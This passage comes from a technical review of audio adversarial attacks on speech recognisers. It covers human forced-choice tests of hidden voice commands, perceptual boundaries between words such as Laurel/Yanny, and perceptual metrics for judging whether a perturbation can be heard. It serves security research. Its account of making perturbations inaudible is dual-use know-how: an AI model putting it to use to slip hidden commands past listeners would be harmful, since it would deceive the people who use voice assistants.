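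They then ran five experiments, each with 100 people recruited online, and registered the designs and analyses in advance. Every question had two possible answers, so guessing would give 50%. All five results were well above that (p < 0.001) and remained significant when the analysis included people who had failed the attention checks.

| Experiment | What people had to do | Correct | Share known, if people guessed the rest |
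|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pick the speech from a clip and its reversed copy | 70.6% | 41% |
| 2 | Say whether a single clip is speech | 62.2% | 24% |
| 3 | Choose the next word of a phrase | 67.6% | 35% |
| 4 | The same, after a single play without hints | 69.8% | 40% |
| 5 | Choose the answer to a spoken sum | 64.6% | 29% |

The last column is a simple correction for guessing. If people know the answer to 40% of the questions and guess the other 60%, they get 40% + 30% = 70% right. Listeners probably have partial knowledge of many clips rather than full knowledge of a few, but the column roughly shows the size of the effect.

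Experiment 1 used 54 familiar phrases, such as "laughter is the best medicine". Reversing a clip keeps its length, loudness and frequencies, so people couldn't use those to find the speech. They were also right 68.9% of the time with the five original clips from *Hidden Voice Commands*. In Experiment 2, people heard one clip at a time, so they couldn't just choose the more speech-like of two. They were right about equally often on forward clips (63.0%) and reversed ones (61.5%).

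Neither experiment shows that anyone understood a word. Natural sounds tend to start abruptly and fade slowly, and reversal turns this around, so people may have used that difference to recognize reversed clips. Experiment 3 tested understanding by cutting off the last word of each phrase. After hearing "it is no use crying over spilled", people chose between "milk" and, for example, "medicine". The wrong option was always the last word of another phrase in the experiment, so no word was a better guess overall. Lepori and Firestone used the 20 phrases that people had classified best in Experiment 2, so the average for all 54 would presumably be lower.

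Someone who hears only a single word like "crying" can still choose "milk". Experiment 5 therefore used sums such as "six minus two", where missing one word usually makes the answer uncertain. Partial hearing could still help a little, because someone who hears only "minus" does better by choosing the smaller number. So Lepori and Firestone looked separately at the questions where this strategy gives the wrong answer, and people still got 67.8% of them right. They conclude that people understood most or all of the words in these clips. That conclusion is reasonable for the questions people got right by listening, but by the correction above, those may be only about three in ten.

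### Why choosing works better than transcribing

Transcription is a demanding test, partly because an unsure answer feels like a wrong one. A listener with a vague impression of "milk" or "silk" may therefore write nothing. A forced-choice test requires an answer, and that vague impression is enough for the listener to choose "milk" over "medicine".

Transcription also requires listeners to choose from their whole vocabulary, whereas people in Experiment 5 knew that the clip would contain two numbers from zero to nine and either "plus" or "minus". A sound that could be many different words in open conversation may fit only one of those. Transcription scoring also usually gives no credit for partly correct answers, as the jump from 1 to 37 transcriptions in *Hidden Voice Commands* shows. Lepori and Firestone accept that a better analysis of free transcriptions might recover some of what their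 own tests found.

Forced choice is the right test of whether a perturbation carries any target content that people can use. But someone who picks "medicine" correctly may not have heard "laughter is the best" as words, so free transcription is still the right test of whether people come to perceive the target.

### How far the result reaches

Lepori and Firestone say that attacks embedded in normal speech "seem particularly difficult to decipher", and that their experiments do not imply that people can understand every kind of attack. They don't claim that people would hear the target in Carlini and Wagner's recordings if tested properly.

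Their clips differ greatly from a perturbed sentence because they contain only the target. A perturbed sentence also contains a much louder message, which covers parts of the perturbation and gives the listener a clear sentence to hear instead.

The clips for Sphinx and DeepSpeech are also optimised differently. The program for Sphinx has to reproduce the typical sound features of every phoneme in the right order, while an attack on DeepSpeech doesn't have to imitate the phonemes. The Sphinx clips are a crude and hurried imitation of speech, so it isn't surprising that people can understand some of it.

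The hidden commands were built from a machine's stored description of speech sounds, with no human voice, yet people could still make out words in them. So a sound computed from a recogniser can carry a message to people, at least if the recogniser describes speech in terms close enough to human hearing. The perturbation-only clips of Schönherr and colleagues suggest that this doesn't hold for the perturbations that modern networks produce. But that test used free transcription, and listeners also made out almost nothing in the hidden commands when tested that way.

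### Hints and replays

People often hear what they expect to hear in unclear speech. This was a problem for Carlini and colleagues, because whoever makes a hidden command already knows what it says and so can't judge how clear it is to others. When they checked their commands by ear, knowing the words should have made "call 911" sound clearer to them, but they judged the mangled version unintelligible and nearly everyone understood it. They suggest that listeners may have been ready to hear the phrase because it is so familiar to Americans.

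The same effect makes demonstrations unreliable. Someone who reads that a recording hides "okay google browse to evil dot com" and then plays it ten times may well start to hear the words, so hearing them doesn't show that they are in the sound. Yakura and Sakuma's results show how readily people report something when given a list. Of the 46 phrases that people picked, 40 were not the attack's target.

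Experiment 3 was open to a subtler version of this. A listener might understand nothing at first, then see the option "medicine", think of "laughter is the best medicine", play the clip again and now hear it. Experiment 4 therefore showed the two options only after the clip had finished. People could still replay it, but Lepori and Firestone separately analysed the trials in which they hadn't. On those trials, nobody had heard the clip with the options in mind, and 69.8% of the answers were correct. (Accuracy for all trials was 67.8%. The small difference doesn't mean that replaying hurts, because people probably replayed the clips they found hardest.)

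Listeners could still compare the options with their memory of the clip, so some may have made sense of it only after they were given the options. But a hint alone can't produce a score above 50%, because the wrong option is a hint too. If the sound fits both equally well, people will choose the wrong one half the time. A score above chance therefore means that the clip contained usable information. Whether people perceived the words before they knew what to listen for depends on the order in which they were given the clip and the options.

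### The missing test

None of these studies played people a perturbed sentence and then made them choose only among possible targets. SirenAttack came close, but it used single words and included the original among the options. Yakura and Sakuma left the original out, but they used music and let people decline to answer. Researchers have run this kind of forced-choice test with altered images.

The experiment would not be hard to set up. Researchers would take a single recording, such as the sentence about the dataset, and compute two perturbations of equal strength, one for "open the front door" and one for "call my brother". Listeners would hear one of the two altered recordings once, then choose which of the two phrases was its target. Hearing the original sentence clearly wouldn't help, because it is the same in both recordings and isn't an option. If listeners choose correctly more than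 half the time, the perturbation must carry something that people can connect with its target. Using many pairs of phrases would prevent a chance resemblance in one pair from deciding the result.

Two additions would make a negative result believable. Some recordings should contain a real voice saying the target at the same signal-to-noise ratio, to check that listeners can pick up speech that faint. Others should contain only the perturbation, because the original audio might be masking something audible. The experiment would also need many more answers than Yakura and Sakuma collected, about 800 for an 80% chance of detecting a true accuracy of 55%. Forty people could provide these by judging 20 recordings each.

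## Where human hearing switches from one word to another

Speech researchers have been making people mishear words without neural networks since the 1950s. They adjust recordings by hand or add random noise so that listeners hear one speech sound as another. Their results show which changes make people hear something else, and how large those changes have to be.

### Formants

The vocal folds produce a buzz containing many frequencies, and the throat and mouth resonate, letting some through more strongly than others. Phoneticians call these resonances formants and number them from the lowest frequency up.

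The simplest model treats the throat and mouth as an even tube, closed at the vocal folds and open at the lips. As *Formant analysis of vertebrate vocalizations* explains, the lowest resonance of such a tube has a wavelength four times the tube's length, and the others are odd multiples of its frequency:

$$F_i = \frac{(2i-1)\,c}{4L},$$

where L is the length of the tube and c is the speed of sound in warm, humid air, about 350 metres per second. A tube of 17.5 cm, roughly the length of a man's vocal tract, has formants at 500, 1,500 and 2,500 Hz. Real vocal tracts aren't even tubes, and speakers reshape theirs all the time with the tongue and lips, which moves the formants. The positions of the first two or three largely determine which vowel people hear. The way the second formant moves next to a consonant helps people tell a "b" from a "d".

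Listeners hear bands of energy at various frequencies and have to work out which band is which formant. Usually only one assignment makes sense, but sometimes two do, and then the same sound can be heard as two different words.

### Finding the switch point

To find out where people switch, researchers make a continuum, which is a series of sounds that changes in small steps from one word to another. They play the steps in random order and ask which word people hear. The psychometric function is the curve that gives the share of people choosing the second word at each step. It often has the shape of a logistic curve,

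$$P(k) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(k-k_0)}},$$

where k is the step, k₀ is the point at which half of the answers go each way, and β sets the steepness.

Suppose there are 11 steps from "bet" to "bat". The table gives the share of "bat" answers for a sharp boundary (β = 1.5) and a gradual one (β = 0.5). The numbers are illustrative and don't come from an experiment.

| Step | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
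|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp boundary | 0% | 1% | 11% | 35% | 71% | 98% | 100% |
| Gradual boundary | 6% | 15% | 33% | 45% | 57% | 79% | 91% |

In the first row, the 50% point lies between steps 6 and 7. Converting the percentages to log odds turns the logistic curve into a straight line, so the point can be found by linear interpolation. The log odds of "bat" are ln(35/65), or about −0.6, at step 6 and ln(71/29), or about 0.9, at step 7. The line rises by 1.5 per step, so it reaches zero, the 50% point, 0.4 of a step after step 6, and k₀ is 6.4. The second row has the same 50% point.

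The rows differ in slope. At the 50% point, a logistic curve rises by β/4 per step, which is 37.5 percentage points for the sharp boundary and 12.5 for the gradual one. Going from 25% to 75% "bat" takes about 1.5 steps at the sharp boundary and 4.4 at the gradual one.

A group's average can change gradually even when each listener switches abruptly from one word to the other. For example, if one listener switches at step 4, another at step 5, and so on up to step 8, the average rises gradually across those steps. A 50% score can therefore mean that everyone is guessing, or that half the group is certain of one word and half is certain of the other.

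For some speech sounds, people can tell two sounds apart more easily if they lie on opposite sides of the boundary than if they lie equally far apart on the same side. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) credits Liberman, Harris and colleagues with first showing this in 1957. A physical change that is almost unnoticeable on one side of the boundary can therefore make people hear a different consonant when a change of the same size crosses it.

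### Laurel and Yanny

In May 2018, a recording of a single word spread across social media because some people heard "Laurel" and others heard "Yanny". The speaker says "laurel". According to *Laurel or Yanny?* (Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, 2018), the clip seems to come from vocabulary.com, and playing it over loudspeakers and re-recording it may have added high-frequency noise.

Choi, Gnanateja and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Laurel vs. Yanny*, trace the ambiguity to an unusually strong resonance that falls from 3,000 Hz to below 2,000 Hz. Listeners hear "Laurel" if they take it for the third formant and "Yanny" if they take it for the second. Gwilliams and Wallisch, in *Immediate ambiguity resolution in speech perception based on prior acoustic experience*, explain that this depends on the strength of the lower frequencies, because the first two formants of "Laurel"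 lie close together. When the low frequencies are strong, listeners can separate those two formants and hear the falling resonance as the third. Weak low frequencies make the two blend into one, so listeners hear the falling resonance as the second.

This suggests an easy way to change which name people hear. Pressnitzer, Graves and colleagues (2018), in *Auditory Perception*, introduced a continuum that Choi and colleagues later rebuilt with 11 steps. Each step mixes a copy of the clip that has only the high frequencies with one that has only the low frequencies, in a different proportion. The sixth step is the original clip. Gwilliams and Wallisch used three versions in a survey of about 8,000 people. Almost 90% heard "Laurel" when a filter weakened the high frequencies, compared with around 30% when it weakened the low ones.

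These changes are as simple as turning a tone control, but they aren't small by the measures used for attacks. On the demonstration page *Laurel or Yanny?*, the psycholinguist Hans Rutger Bosker moves from one name to the other in 6 dB steps, raising the frequencies on one side of 1,000 Hz and lowering those on the other. Raising the high frequencies by 6 dB doubles their amplitude, so the perturbation contains a full copy of them. Lowering the low frequencies by 6 dB halves their amplitude, so the perturbation also contains an inverted copy of them at half amplitude. Even one such step therefore has a signal-to-noise ratio between 0 and 6 dB, depending on how the clip's energy is split between high and low frequencies. By comparison, the perturbations needed in Pizarro and colleagues' attacks on Whisper were hundreds of times weaker than the speech.

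Bosker also shifted the boundary by changing what people heard before the word. In *Putting Laurel and Yanny in context*, over 500 people heard a six-step continuum in which a spoken telephone number, 496-0356, came before the name. Sometimes the number contained only frequencies below 1,000 Hz, and sometimes only those above. People reported "Yanny" slightly more often after the low-frequency number and "Laurel" more often after the high-frequency one. Bosker proposes that the number makes the ear less sensitive to the frequencies it contains, so the others stand out in the name that follows. The same people gave different answers to the same clip, so the effect can't come from differences between listeners.

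This means that an attacker's perturbation doesn't have to overlap the word it changes. It also means that a listener may hear a recording near the boundary as the other word for reasons unrelated to the attack, such as what they heard just before.

### One clip, many boundaries

The boundary differs between listeners. In *Factors affecting the percept of Yanny v. Laurel (or mixed)*, Leemann, Jeszenszky and colleagues played the original clip once to 974 speakers of Swiss German. Of these, 62.2% heard "Yanny" and 26.4% heard "Laurel". Among Bosker's listeners, about 30% had heard "Yanny" and about 60% "Laurel".

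Language may explain part of the difference, but age and equipment matter too. People lose sensitivity to high frequencies as they get older, and Gwilliams and Wallisch found that "Laurel" answers rise steeply with age until the late forties. In the Swiss study, 75.9% of laptop listeners heard "Yanny", compared with 56.4% of Android phone listeners. Choi and colleagues tested 598 people on their 11 steps, three times per step, and found more "Laurel" answers among older people, men, and people wearing headphones or earbuds.

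Some listeners hear a different word years later. Of 26 people who remembered hearing only "Yanny", 38% now heard "Laurel", while only one of 55 people changed from "Laurel" to "Yanny". Ageing ears would produce this pattern, though different equipment could contribute, and people may misremember what they heard in 2018.

Within a single session, however, most people hear one name and are sure of it. Gwilliams and Wallisch contrast this with drawings such as the Necker cube, which keep flipping as people look at them. Pressnitzer and colleagues point out that people often don't notice the ambiguity. A listener who has crossed the boundary in perturbed speech may therefore not realize that another message could be heard.

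Choi and colleagues also looked for the split in brain activity. They recorded the frequency-following response, an electrical signal that tracks the waveform of a sound, from 32 young adults, and found no significant difference between people who heard the clip differently. The ear may deliver much the same signal to both groups, with the difference arising later, but a null result from 32 people is weak evidence for this.

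Studies that offer only two names make the boundary look sharper than it is. When Leemann and colleagues played the best-known example of a sound with two readings and let people report whatever they heard, 11.4% reported both names, neither, or something in between such as "Yowrel". Among listeners over 60, the figure was 18.5%.

Guan and Valiant (2019) argue in *A Surprising Density of Illusionable Natural Speech* that the clip is not a freak accident, and they produced several new clips of the same kind. Leemann and colleagues cite an estimate that about 2% of English words can be heard in two ways. That is common enough to make the phenomenon real, but most words would have no second reading for an attacker to exploit.

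Most of Guan and Valiant's work concerns the McGurk effect, in which a video of someone mouthing a different sound changes what people hear. They dubbed ordinary sentences over mismatched lip movements, and the share of sentences that viewers got wrong rose from 13.4% to 32.8%. One viewer heard "I'll tell you some day" as "I'll tell you Sunday." Guan and Valiant don't regard these clips as a strict human counterpart of adversarial examples, because a mismatched video isn't close to anything people normally encounter.

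### When noise makes people hear the same wrong word

The Laurel and Yanny recording shows that a sound can be heard as either of two words. Adding noise to a clear word can make it unintelligible, but people who mishear it tend to give a variety of answers rather than the same wrong word. The *English Consistent Confusion Corpus* is a public collection of exceptions, noisy words that many people mishear in the same way.

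*A corpus of noise-induced word misperceptions for English* (Marxer, Barker and colleagues, 2016) reports 3,207 consistent misperceptions from over 300,000 presentations to 212 listeners. A misperception counts as consistent if at least six listeners report the same wrong word in no more than 15 presentations, according to *Language effects in noise-induced word misperceptions* (Garcia Lecumberri, Barker and colleagues, 2016). Six out of 15 is 40%, so a misperception can count as consistent without a majority of listeners reporting the same wrong word.

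The corpus provides little evidence of how often this happens with ordinary noise, because the software dropped combinations of word and noise that seemed unlikely to produce a shared mistake and played the promising ones to more people. About 9,000 combinations remain in the corpus, and roughly a third of them meet the criterion.

About 40% of the mistakes involve a single speech sound, such as "pleasant" heard as "peasant". In others, the word heard has nothing in common with the original, such as "pool" heard as "design". Cooke, Garcia Lecumberri and colleagues (2019), in *Lexical frequency effects in English and Spanish word misperceptions*, describe two ways this can happen.

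People sometimes hear a different word because they borrow sounds from the background. Listeners heard "wife" as "twice" against a babble of four voices, because the babble contained a "t" and an "s" at the right moments and they attached those sounds to the word. This is a small-scale version of mixing in another voice.

The other is filling in sounds that the noise hides. When "clinic" was played in steady noise with no other speech in it, listeners heard "finish". Cooke and colleagues suggest that the noise masked the consonants but left the two vowels, and that listeners chose a word that fitted. They tended to choose common words, and across the English corpus the words they heard are on average about 2.75 times as common as the words spoken.

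The second kind is more relevant to perturbations computed from text, which also don't contain a recording of the target. Of the 3,198 English cases that Cooke and colleagues analysed, 2,264 come from noise without words. So a perturbation doesn't have to contain speech for several people to hear the same new word.

However, the perturbations were strong, with an average signal-to-noise ratio of −5.5 dB for the two kinds of wordless noise. The researchers tried many noises and kept those that worked. They didn't choose the wrong words in advance, so this corresponds to an untargeted attack. Listeners also heard the words in isolation, so they had no surrounding sentence from which to tell that "finish" made no sense.

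### A map of what pushes listeners

The corpus shows that particular noises lead to particular mistakes, but not directly which part of the noise is responsible. Reverse correlation can show this. The researcher adds fresh random noise to a sound on every trial, records the answer, and looks for what the noises that preceded a given answer have in common. *FastACI* (Osses, Le Bagousse and Varnet, 2025) traces the method back to experiments in the 1970s in which people tried to detect a tone in noise.

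Varnet, Knoblauch and colleagues (2013), in *Using auditory classification images for the identification of fine acoustic cues*, applied the method to the nonsense words "aba" and "ada". Three listeners, two of them authors, each judged 10,000 noisy recordings. The program kept adjusting the level of the word so that about 75% of the answers were right, which kept the word audible while the noise could still change the answer.

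In its simplest form, the analysis averages all the noises that led to "aba" and subtracts the average of all those that led to "ada". Varnet and colleagues used a more efficient version. They divided each noise into 1,380 cells, each covering about 12 milliseconds and 86 Hz, and measured the power in each cell. They then fitted the logistic curve from above, with a weighted sum of the cells in place of the step:

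$$P(\text{“aba”}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(X\cdot\beta + s)}}.$$

Here X is the list of powers, β is a list of weights, one for each cell, and s depends on which word was in the recording. Because 1,380 separate weights would mostly fit chance patterns, the fit also favours weights that change smoothly from one cell to the next. A map of the weights by time and frequency is called an auditory classification image.

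The strongest weights lie on the second formant, where it moves into and out of the consonant. Extra noise around 2,000 Hz makes that formant sound higher and pushes people toward hearing "ada", while noise around 1,500 Hz pushes them toward "aba". Noise near the end of the first vowel also affects which word people hear, although that vowel was the same recording in both words. People seem to judge the second formant after the consonant relative to where it was before the consonant.

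A simple program that compared each noisy sound with the two clean recordings produced a very different map. The program relied mostly on the start of the first formant, where the two recordings differ most in power. So the cue that best separates two sounds for a machine isn't necessarily the one people use.

### How close the map comes to a gradient

The weights in this map are the human counterpart of the slopes that guide an attack on a recogniser. In the fitted formula, the log odds of "aba" are X·β + s, so their slope with respect to any cell is that cell's weight. For illustration, if a cell has a weight of −0.02, adding 10 units of power there lowers the log odds by 0.2, and an undecided listener's chance of answering "aba" falls from 50% to 45%. In principle, one could design a noise that makes people hear "ada" by adding power wherever the map favours it.

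The comparison fails in several ways, and the first is the time required. Carlini and Wagner's program can compute a full set of exact slopes 5,000 times in about an hour. Varnet and colleagues needed around 6,000 trials, or nearly two hours of listening, for one reliable estimate of 1,380 slopes. Repeating that 5,000 times would take about 9,000 hours. This is the practical reason to use a model to guide the perturbation, even if the aim is to change what people hear.

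The formula is also linear inside the curve, so each cell's weight stays the same whatever the other cells contain. A network's gradient changes with the input, so attacks recompute it at each step. Human hearing isn't linear either. Varnet and colleagues found that the map changed with the noise level and that the earlier cue counted for more in stronger noise, so a map made at one noise level may be misleading at another.

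Listeners also differ. In *A microscopic investigation of the effect of random envelope fluctuations* (2024), Osses and Varnet tested 12 people with 4,000 trials in each of three kinds of noise. Of the 36 resulting maps, 27 predicted new answers from the same person better than chance. For two people, the analysis found no usable pattern in the white-noise trials.

The effect is modest even where it is reliable. Osses and Varnet estimate that the details of the noise accounted for 8.1% of the answers in white noise and 13.3% in a noise with stronger fluctuations. These are lower limits, because a linear formula misses any effect that depends on a combination of cells. The noises were also random, and a noise designed from the map should have a larger effect, just as a computed perturbation affects a recogniser far more than random noise of the same strength.

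Most of this work concerns one consonant at a time. The experiments that Osses and colleagues list include a few longer phrases, such as the French "c'est l'amie" and "c'est la mie", which contain the same speech sounds but divide into words differently. Even this is a much smaller change than turning a sentence about a dataset into a command to open a website.

### Whether audio models switch where people do

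A model could stand in for a listener if it switched from one word to another at the same points as the listener. *Auditory Illusion Benchmark for Large Audio Language Models* (Kim, Hong and Lee, 2026) comes closest to testing this for models that answer questions about sound. Its ten illusions don't include Laurel and Yanny or any other series of sounds running from one word to another, so it can't locate a switch point. It can show whether models report what people hear when that differs from the physical sound.

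In phonemic restoration, one of the speech illusions, people hear a complete word although a noise has replaced part of it. The benchmark scores a model by the share of its answers that match people's usual answer, minus the share that match the physical sound. People score 1.0 by definition. The best model, Audio Flamingo 3, averaged 0.455.

Even these scores overstate how closely the models resemble human listeners. A program that always gave the most common illusion answer without listening would score 0.799, so Kim and colleagues also included control sounds without an illusion. Audio Flamingo 3 answered only 57% of those correctly. Rewording the question changed some scores by as much as 0.6, more than most differences between models. The human data are also limited, since they come from 20 people with absolute pitch, chosen because some of the illusions require naming notes.

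Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers mostly matched the physical sound when an illusion came from basic acoustics, but often matched what people hear when the illusion also depended on knowledge of language or music. Kim and colleagues suspect that such models have learned what people expect to hear without processing sound as the ear does.

*VocalGrad* (2026) tests whether models can follow gradual changes in a voice, such as its pitch, speed or roughness. People were right 94.4% of the time, while the best model reached 51.8%, barely above chance. If a model can't tell which way a sound is changing, it makes little sense to ask where it places a boundary along the scale.

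These models chat about audio, but most attacks on speech use recognisers. *Perceptual compensation for tonal context in self-supervised speech models* (2026) allows a more direct comparison for wav2vec 2.0, the network behind one of the recognisers attacked earlier. It uses Mandarin, where the pitch contour of a syllable can change the word. Each series moves from one tone to another in 14 steps, with a different syllable in front, much like Bosker's telephone number. A network always gives the same answer to the same clip, so a single series can't yield percentages like those from a group of listeners. The study therefore builds about 13,700 series from the voices of forty speakers, so that a psychometric function can be drawn for the network and laid over the human one.

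## Measuring whether a change can be heard

As a perturbation grows, people can usually hear a change in the recording well before they hear different words. A listening test measures this detection threshold directly, but listening tests are slow, so most papers on attacks report a number computed from the original and altered recordings. Stating how large a perturbation must be before people hear the target requires the same kind of number, and the answer depends heavily on which measure one uses.

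### Peak level

Written out, the peak measure of Carlini and Wagner is

$$\text{dB}(x) = \max_i\, 20\log_{10}|x_i|, \qquad \text{dB}_x(\delta) = \text{dB}(\delta) - \text{dB}(x).$$

A result of x dB corresponds to an amplitude ratio of 10^(x/20). For −30 dB the ratio is 10^(−1.5), or about 0.032, so the perturbation's peak is 3.2% of the speech's peak. If the speech peaks at 10,000, no sample changes by more than 316.

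A perturbation that changes only one sample of a four-second clip, by 316, is a click lasting a sixteenth of a millisecond. Changing all 64,000 samples by 316, up or down at random, produces a steady hiss. Both perturbations score −30 dB, although the hiss has 64,000 times the energy of the click, or 48 dB more. A listener could easily miss the click under a loud vowel but would probably hear the hiss in every pause.

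The peak of the original recording can also make the score misleading. If the speech peaks at 3,000 but a bump to the microphone produces one sample at 30,000, every perturbation of that recording scores 20 dB better, even though it is no harder to hear in the rest of the clip.

Carlini and Wagner say the measure may not be perfect, but they expect a perturbation to be imperceptible if it is small enough. They compare their average of −31 dB to the difference between a person talking and the ambient noise in a quiet room. This comparison doesn't entirely support their expectation, because people can hear the noise of a quiet room once the talking stops.

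### Signal-to-noise ratio

The signal-to-noise ratio averages power over the whole clip, so it does distinguish the click from the hiss, but it doesn't depend on when the noise occurs. Suppose half of a recording is speech with a power of 1, and the other half is pauses with background sound at a power of 0.0001. A steady hiss with a power of 0.001 gives an overall ratio of 27 dB. The ratio is 30 dB during the speech but −10 dB in the pauses, where the hiss has ten times the power of the background. If the attacker moved all of the hiss's energy into the speech, the pauses would contain no hiss, but the overall ratio would still be 27 dB.

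*TransferBreaker* uses this limit of 27 dB. Its perturbations have about 1/500 of the speech's energy and are spread almost evenly over time. The paper describes them as a steady background hiss that may be faintly audible in pauses.

The ratio doesn't depend on frequency either. In the masking example given earlier, an 80 dB peak at 1,000 Hz hid a 50 dB component one Bark higher, but didn't hide the same component one Bark lower. The component adds the same power to δ in both places, so the ratio is the same.

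Listeners' ratings show the same problem. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* compared each adversarial perturbation with white noise of the same energy, and 20 people rated recordings containing one or the other. Recordings with adversarial perturbations consistently got better ratings, especially at higher strengths. Tests of how much random noise speech can withstand are therefore only a rough guide for adversarial perturbations.

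### A listening test of the usual limit

Vadillo and Santana (2020), in *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples*, tested whether people can hear perturbations that count as small. They used a limit of −32 dB by peak level, which earlier papers on speech attacks treated as acceptable.

They attacked a small network that classifies one-second recordings as one of ten commands, "unknown" or "silence". Each perturbation had to work on any recording of one class, for example any "yes", and the attack succeeded if the network gave any wrong answer. They chose this kind of perturbation because it has to be stronger than one computed for a single recording, which had seemed undoubtedly imperceptible to them in a first trial.

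The perturbations looked very quiet when measured by peak level. The average for each spoken class was between −40 and −48 dB, and at least 89% of the recordings in each class were below −32 dB.

The preprint reports results from 18 listeners. The journal version, Vadillo Jueguen and Santana Hermida (2022), reports results from 36 and reaches the same conclusion. It is by the same two researchers, listed under their full surnames. The detailed results below are from the preprint.

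Each person heard recordings from one of three loudness groups. They listened to 12 clips, some clean and some altered, named the command in each, and rated how natural the clip sounded from 1 to 5. They then did six ABX trials. In an ABX trial, a listener hears the clean and the altered clip in either order, then hears one of them again and has to say which it was, so someone who guesses will be right 50% of the time on average.

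| Loudness of the original | Correct answers in 36 ABX trials |
|---|---|
| Low | 97.2% |
| Medium | 91.7% |
| High | 55.6% |

With quiet and medium recordings, people almost always heard the difference. With loud ones they may have been guessing, although 36 trials are too few to rule out a true rate as high as 72%. The naturalness ratings fit this pattern, with 86.9% of the altered clips in the quiet group getting a 1 or 2, compared with 14.7% of the clean ones. People could still recognize the words. They misnamed only 13 of 216 clips, and 9 of those were clean.

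The experiment is good evidence against the −32 dB limit, but weaker evidence against using peak level to rank clips. Each perturbation had a fixed strength, so it was stronger relative to a quiet recording, and the peak measure accounts for this. The few recordings above −32 dB were presumably among the quiet ones, so they can't explain why listeners did nearly as well on the medium group. But the preprint groups the answers by loudness and doesn't compare each clip's score with listeners' answers about that clip, so it doesn't show how often the peak measure ranks two clips in the wrong order.

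Vadillo and Santana propose measuring the spoken part and the background separately. The spoken part is the continuous stretch that contains 95% of the recording's energy. They also replace the peak with the average size of the samples,

$$\text{dB}_{\text{mean}}(x) = 20\log_{10}\Big(\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}|x_i|\Big),$$

where d is the number of samples. By this measure, most of the perturbations exceeded −32 dB in the background, and about half exceeded −20 dB. Their demonstration page, *On the Human Evaluation of Audio Adversarial Examples*, gives both scores for several clips whose perturbations it describes as easy to detect:

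| Peak level, whole clip | Level in the background part |
|---|---|
| −25 dB | −9 dB |
| −30 dB | −13 dB |
| −32 dB | −7 dB |
| −35 dB | −8 dB |
| −40 dB | −19 dB |

The fourth clip is 10 dB better than the first by peak level, but 1 dB worse in the background. Another clip on the page reaches −32 dB in the background, but only at a peak level of −50 dB.

The split works for single words, but in a sentence, the stretch with 95% of the energy contains all the short pauses between words, where a hiss is easiest to hear.

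### DPAM

Another approach is to fit a measure to people's answers. *A Differentiable Perceptual Audio Metric Learned from Just Noticeable Differences* (Manocha, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2020) did this for speech, producing a measure known as DPAM.

The test starts with a clip of about 2.5 seconds, which may already be degraded. A second version adds a distortion with a strength ρ between 0 and 100. An online worker hears both and says whether they are exactly the same. Very large and very small values of ρ produce obvious answers, so the program searches for the worker's just noticeable difference, the strength at which the worker is equally likely to answer "same" or "different".

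It assumes that the chance of answering "different" rises with ρ along a cumulative normal curve c, which has much the same shape as the psychometric functions for words. After each answer, it finds the centre μ and spread σ of the curve that make all the answers so far most probable, by maximising

$$\mathcal{L}(\mu,\sigma^2) = \prod_j \big[(1-h_j)(1-c(\rho_j)) + h_j\,c(\rho_j)\big],$$

where h is 1 for "different" and 0 for "same". The next pair then has strength μ. For example, if a worker has answered "same" at 20 and 35 and "different" at 45 and 60, the next strength will be around 40. The program discarded anyone who got one of six obvious comparisons wrong. This left about 55,000 judgements, split almost evenly between "same" and "different".

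The next step is to train a neural network on these judgements. Both versions of a clip pass through the same 14 layers, and each layer l turns a clip into a grid of activations F with T time steps and C channels. The distance between the clips is

$$D(x, x') = \sum_l \frac{1}{T_l C_l}\,\big\| w_l \odot \big(F_l(x) - F_l(x')\big)\big\|_1,$$

which means that one takes the difference at every point of the grid, multiplies it by the channel's weight w, and averages the absolute values. Suppose a layer has one time step and two channels with weights 2 and 0.1. If a distortion changes the activations by 0.3 and 0.1, the layer contributes (0.6 + 0.01)/2, or about 0.31, nearly all of it from the first channel. A small second network converts D into a probability that people will answer "different". Training adjusts the layers, the weights and the second network until these probabilities fit the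 judgements.

DPAM outputs a number, D, for a new pair of recordings. D is zero for identical recordings, has no unit, and should grow as the difference becomes easier to hear.

The training clips were all speech, and the distortions were typical of telephone calls and ordinary recordings: added noise at 2 to 66 dB, echo, compression, boosted or weakened frequency bands, pops and dropouts. Manocha and colleagues then tested DPAM on other researchers' data, in which people had said which of two altered clips sounded closer to the original. For clips with subtle differences at high frequencies, DPAM matched people's choices 87.7% of the time. Mean squared error, which is closely related to the signal-to-noise ratio, matched them 49% of the time, about the same as chance.

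### CDPAM

DPAM works best near the detection threshold. In *CDPAM*, Manocha, Jin and colleagues (2021) report that DPAM does poorly on distortions outside its training range, and they expect it to be less reliable for large differences. A perturbation strong enough to change the words people hear would probably be a large difference. The paper also introduces a new metric, called CDPAM.

The first stage needs no listeners and uses about 100,000 examples. It uses contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar outputs for examples that belong together and dissimilar outputs for the rest. The network outputs 1,024 numbers for each clip. Half of them should match when two clips contain different speech with the same distortion, and the other half when they contain the same speech with different distortions. This separates how a clip sounds from what it contains.

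In the second stage, a small network learns from the 55,000 judgements collected for DPAM to turn the outputs for two clips into a distance. The third stage adds about 30,000 judgements of which of two clips is closer to a reference. These clips have the same kinds of distortion, at strengths well above the threshold.

CDPAM also outputs a single distance. On clips with the distortions used in training, it matched people's choice of clip 87.7% of the time, compared with 71.8% for DPAM. On the subtle high-frequency differences, it matched 75.9% of the time, compared with 87.7% for DPAM. So DPAM seems better for testing whether people can hear a subtle change, and CDPAM for measuring how different two clips sound when the change is clearly audible.

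CDPAM computes the distance only from the half of the description that is meant to be independent of the content. This matters a great deal for target messages, because the distance should be small even if someone replaced "yes" with a clean recording of "no" from the same voice and room. Manocha and colleagues would like to add similarity of content.

### Learned metrics on attacks

Neither DPAM nor CDPAM had adversarial perturbations in its training data, but researchers still use such metrics to evaluate attacks. *FoolHD* (2020), an attack on software that identifies speakers, measures imperceptibility partly with a distance computed by a network trained on people's comparisons. A low distance is good evidence that people won't notice the change only if the network's distances match people's judgments even for unfamiliar patterns.

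Attacks on related networks give some reason for doubt. DNSMOS is a neural network that rates the quality of a single recording. *On the robustness of non-intrusive speech quality model by adversarial examples* (2022) describes perturbations that steer its ratings but are hardly noticeable to listeners. *Attacking UTMOS* (2026), which covers another such network, points out that these attacks are harder than attacks on recognisers, because changing the waveform can easily change the quality people hear too.

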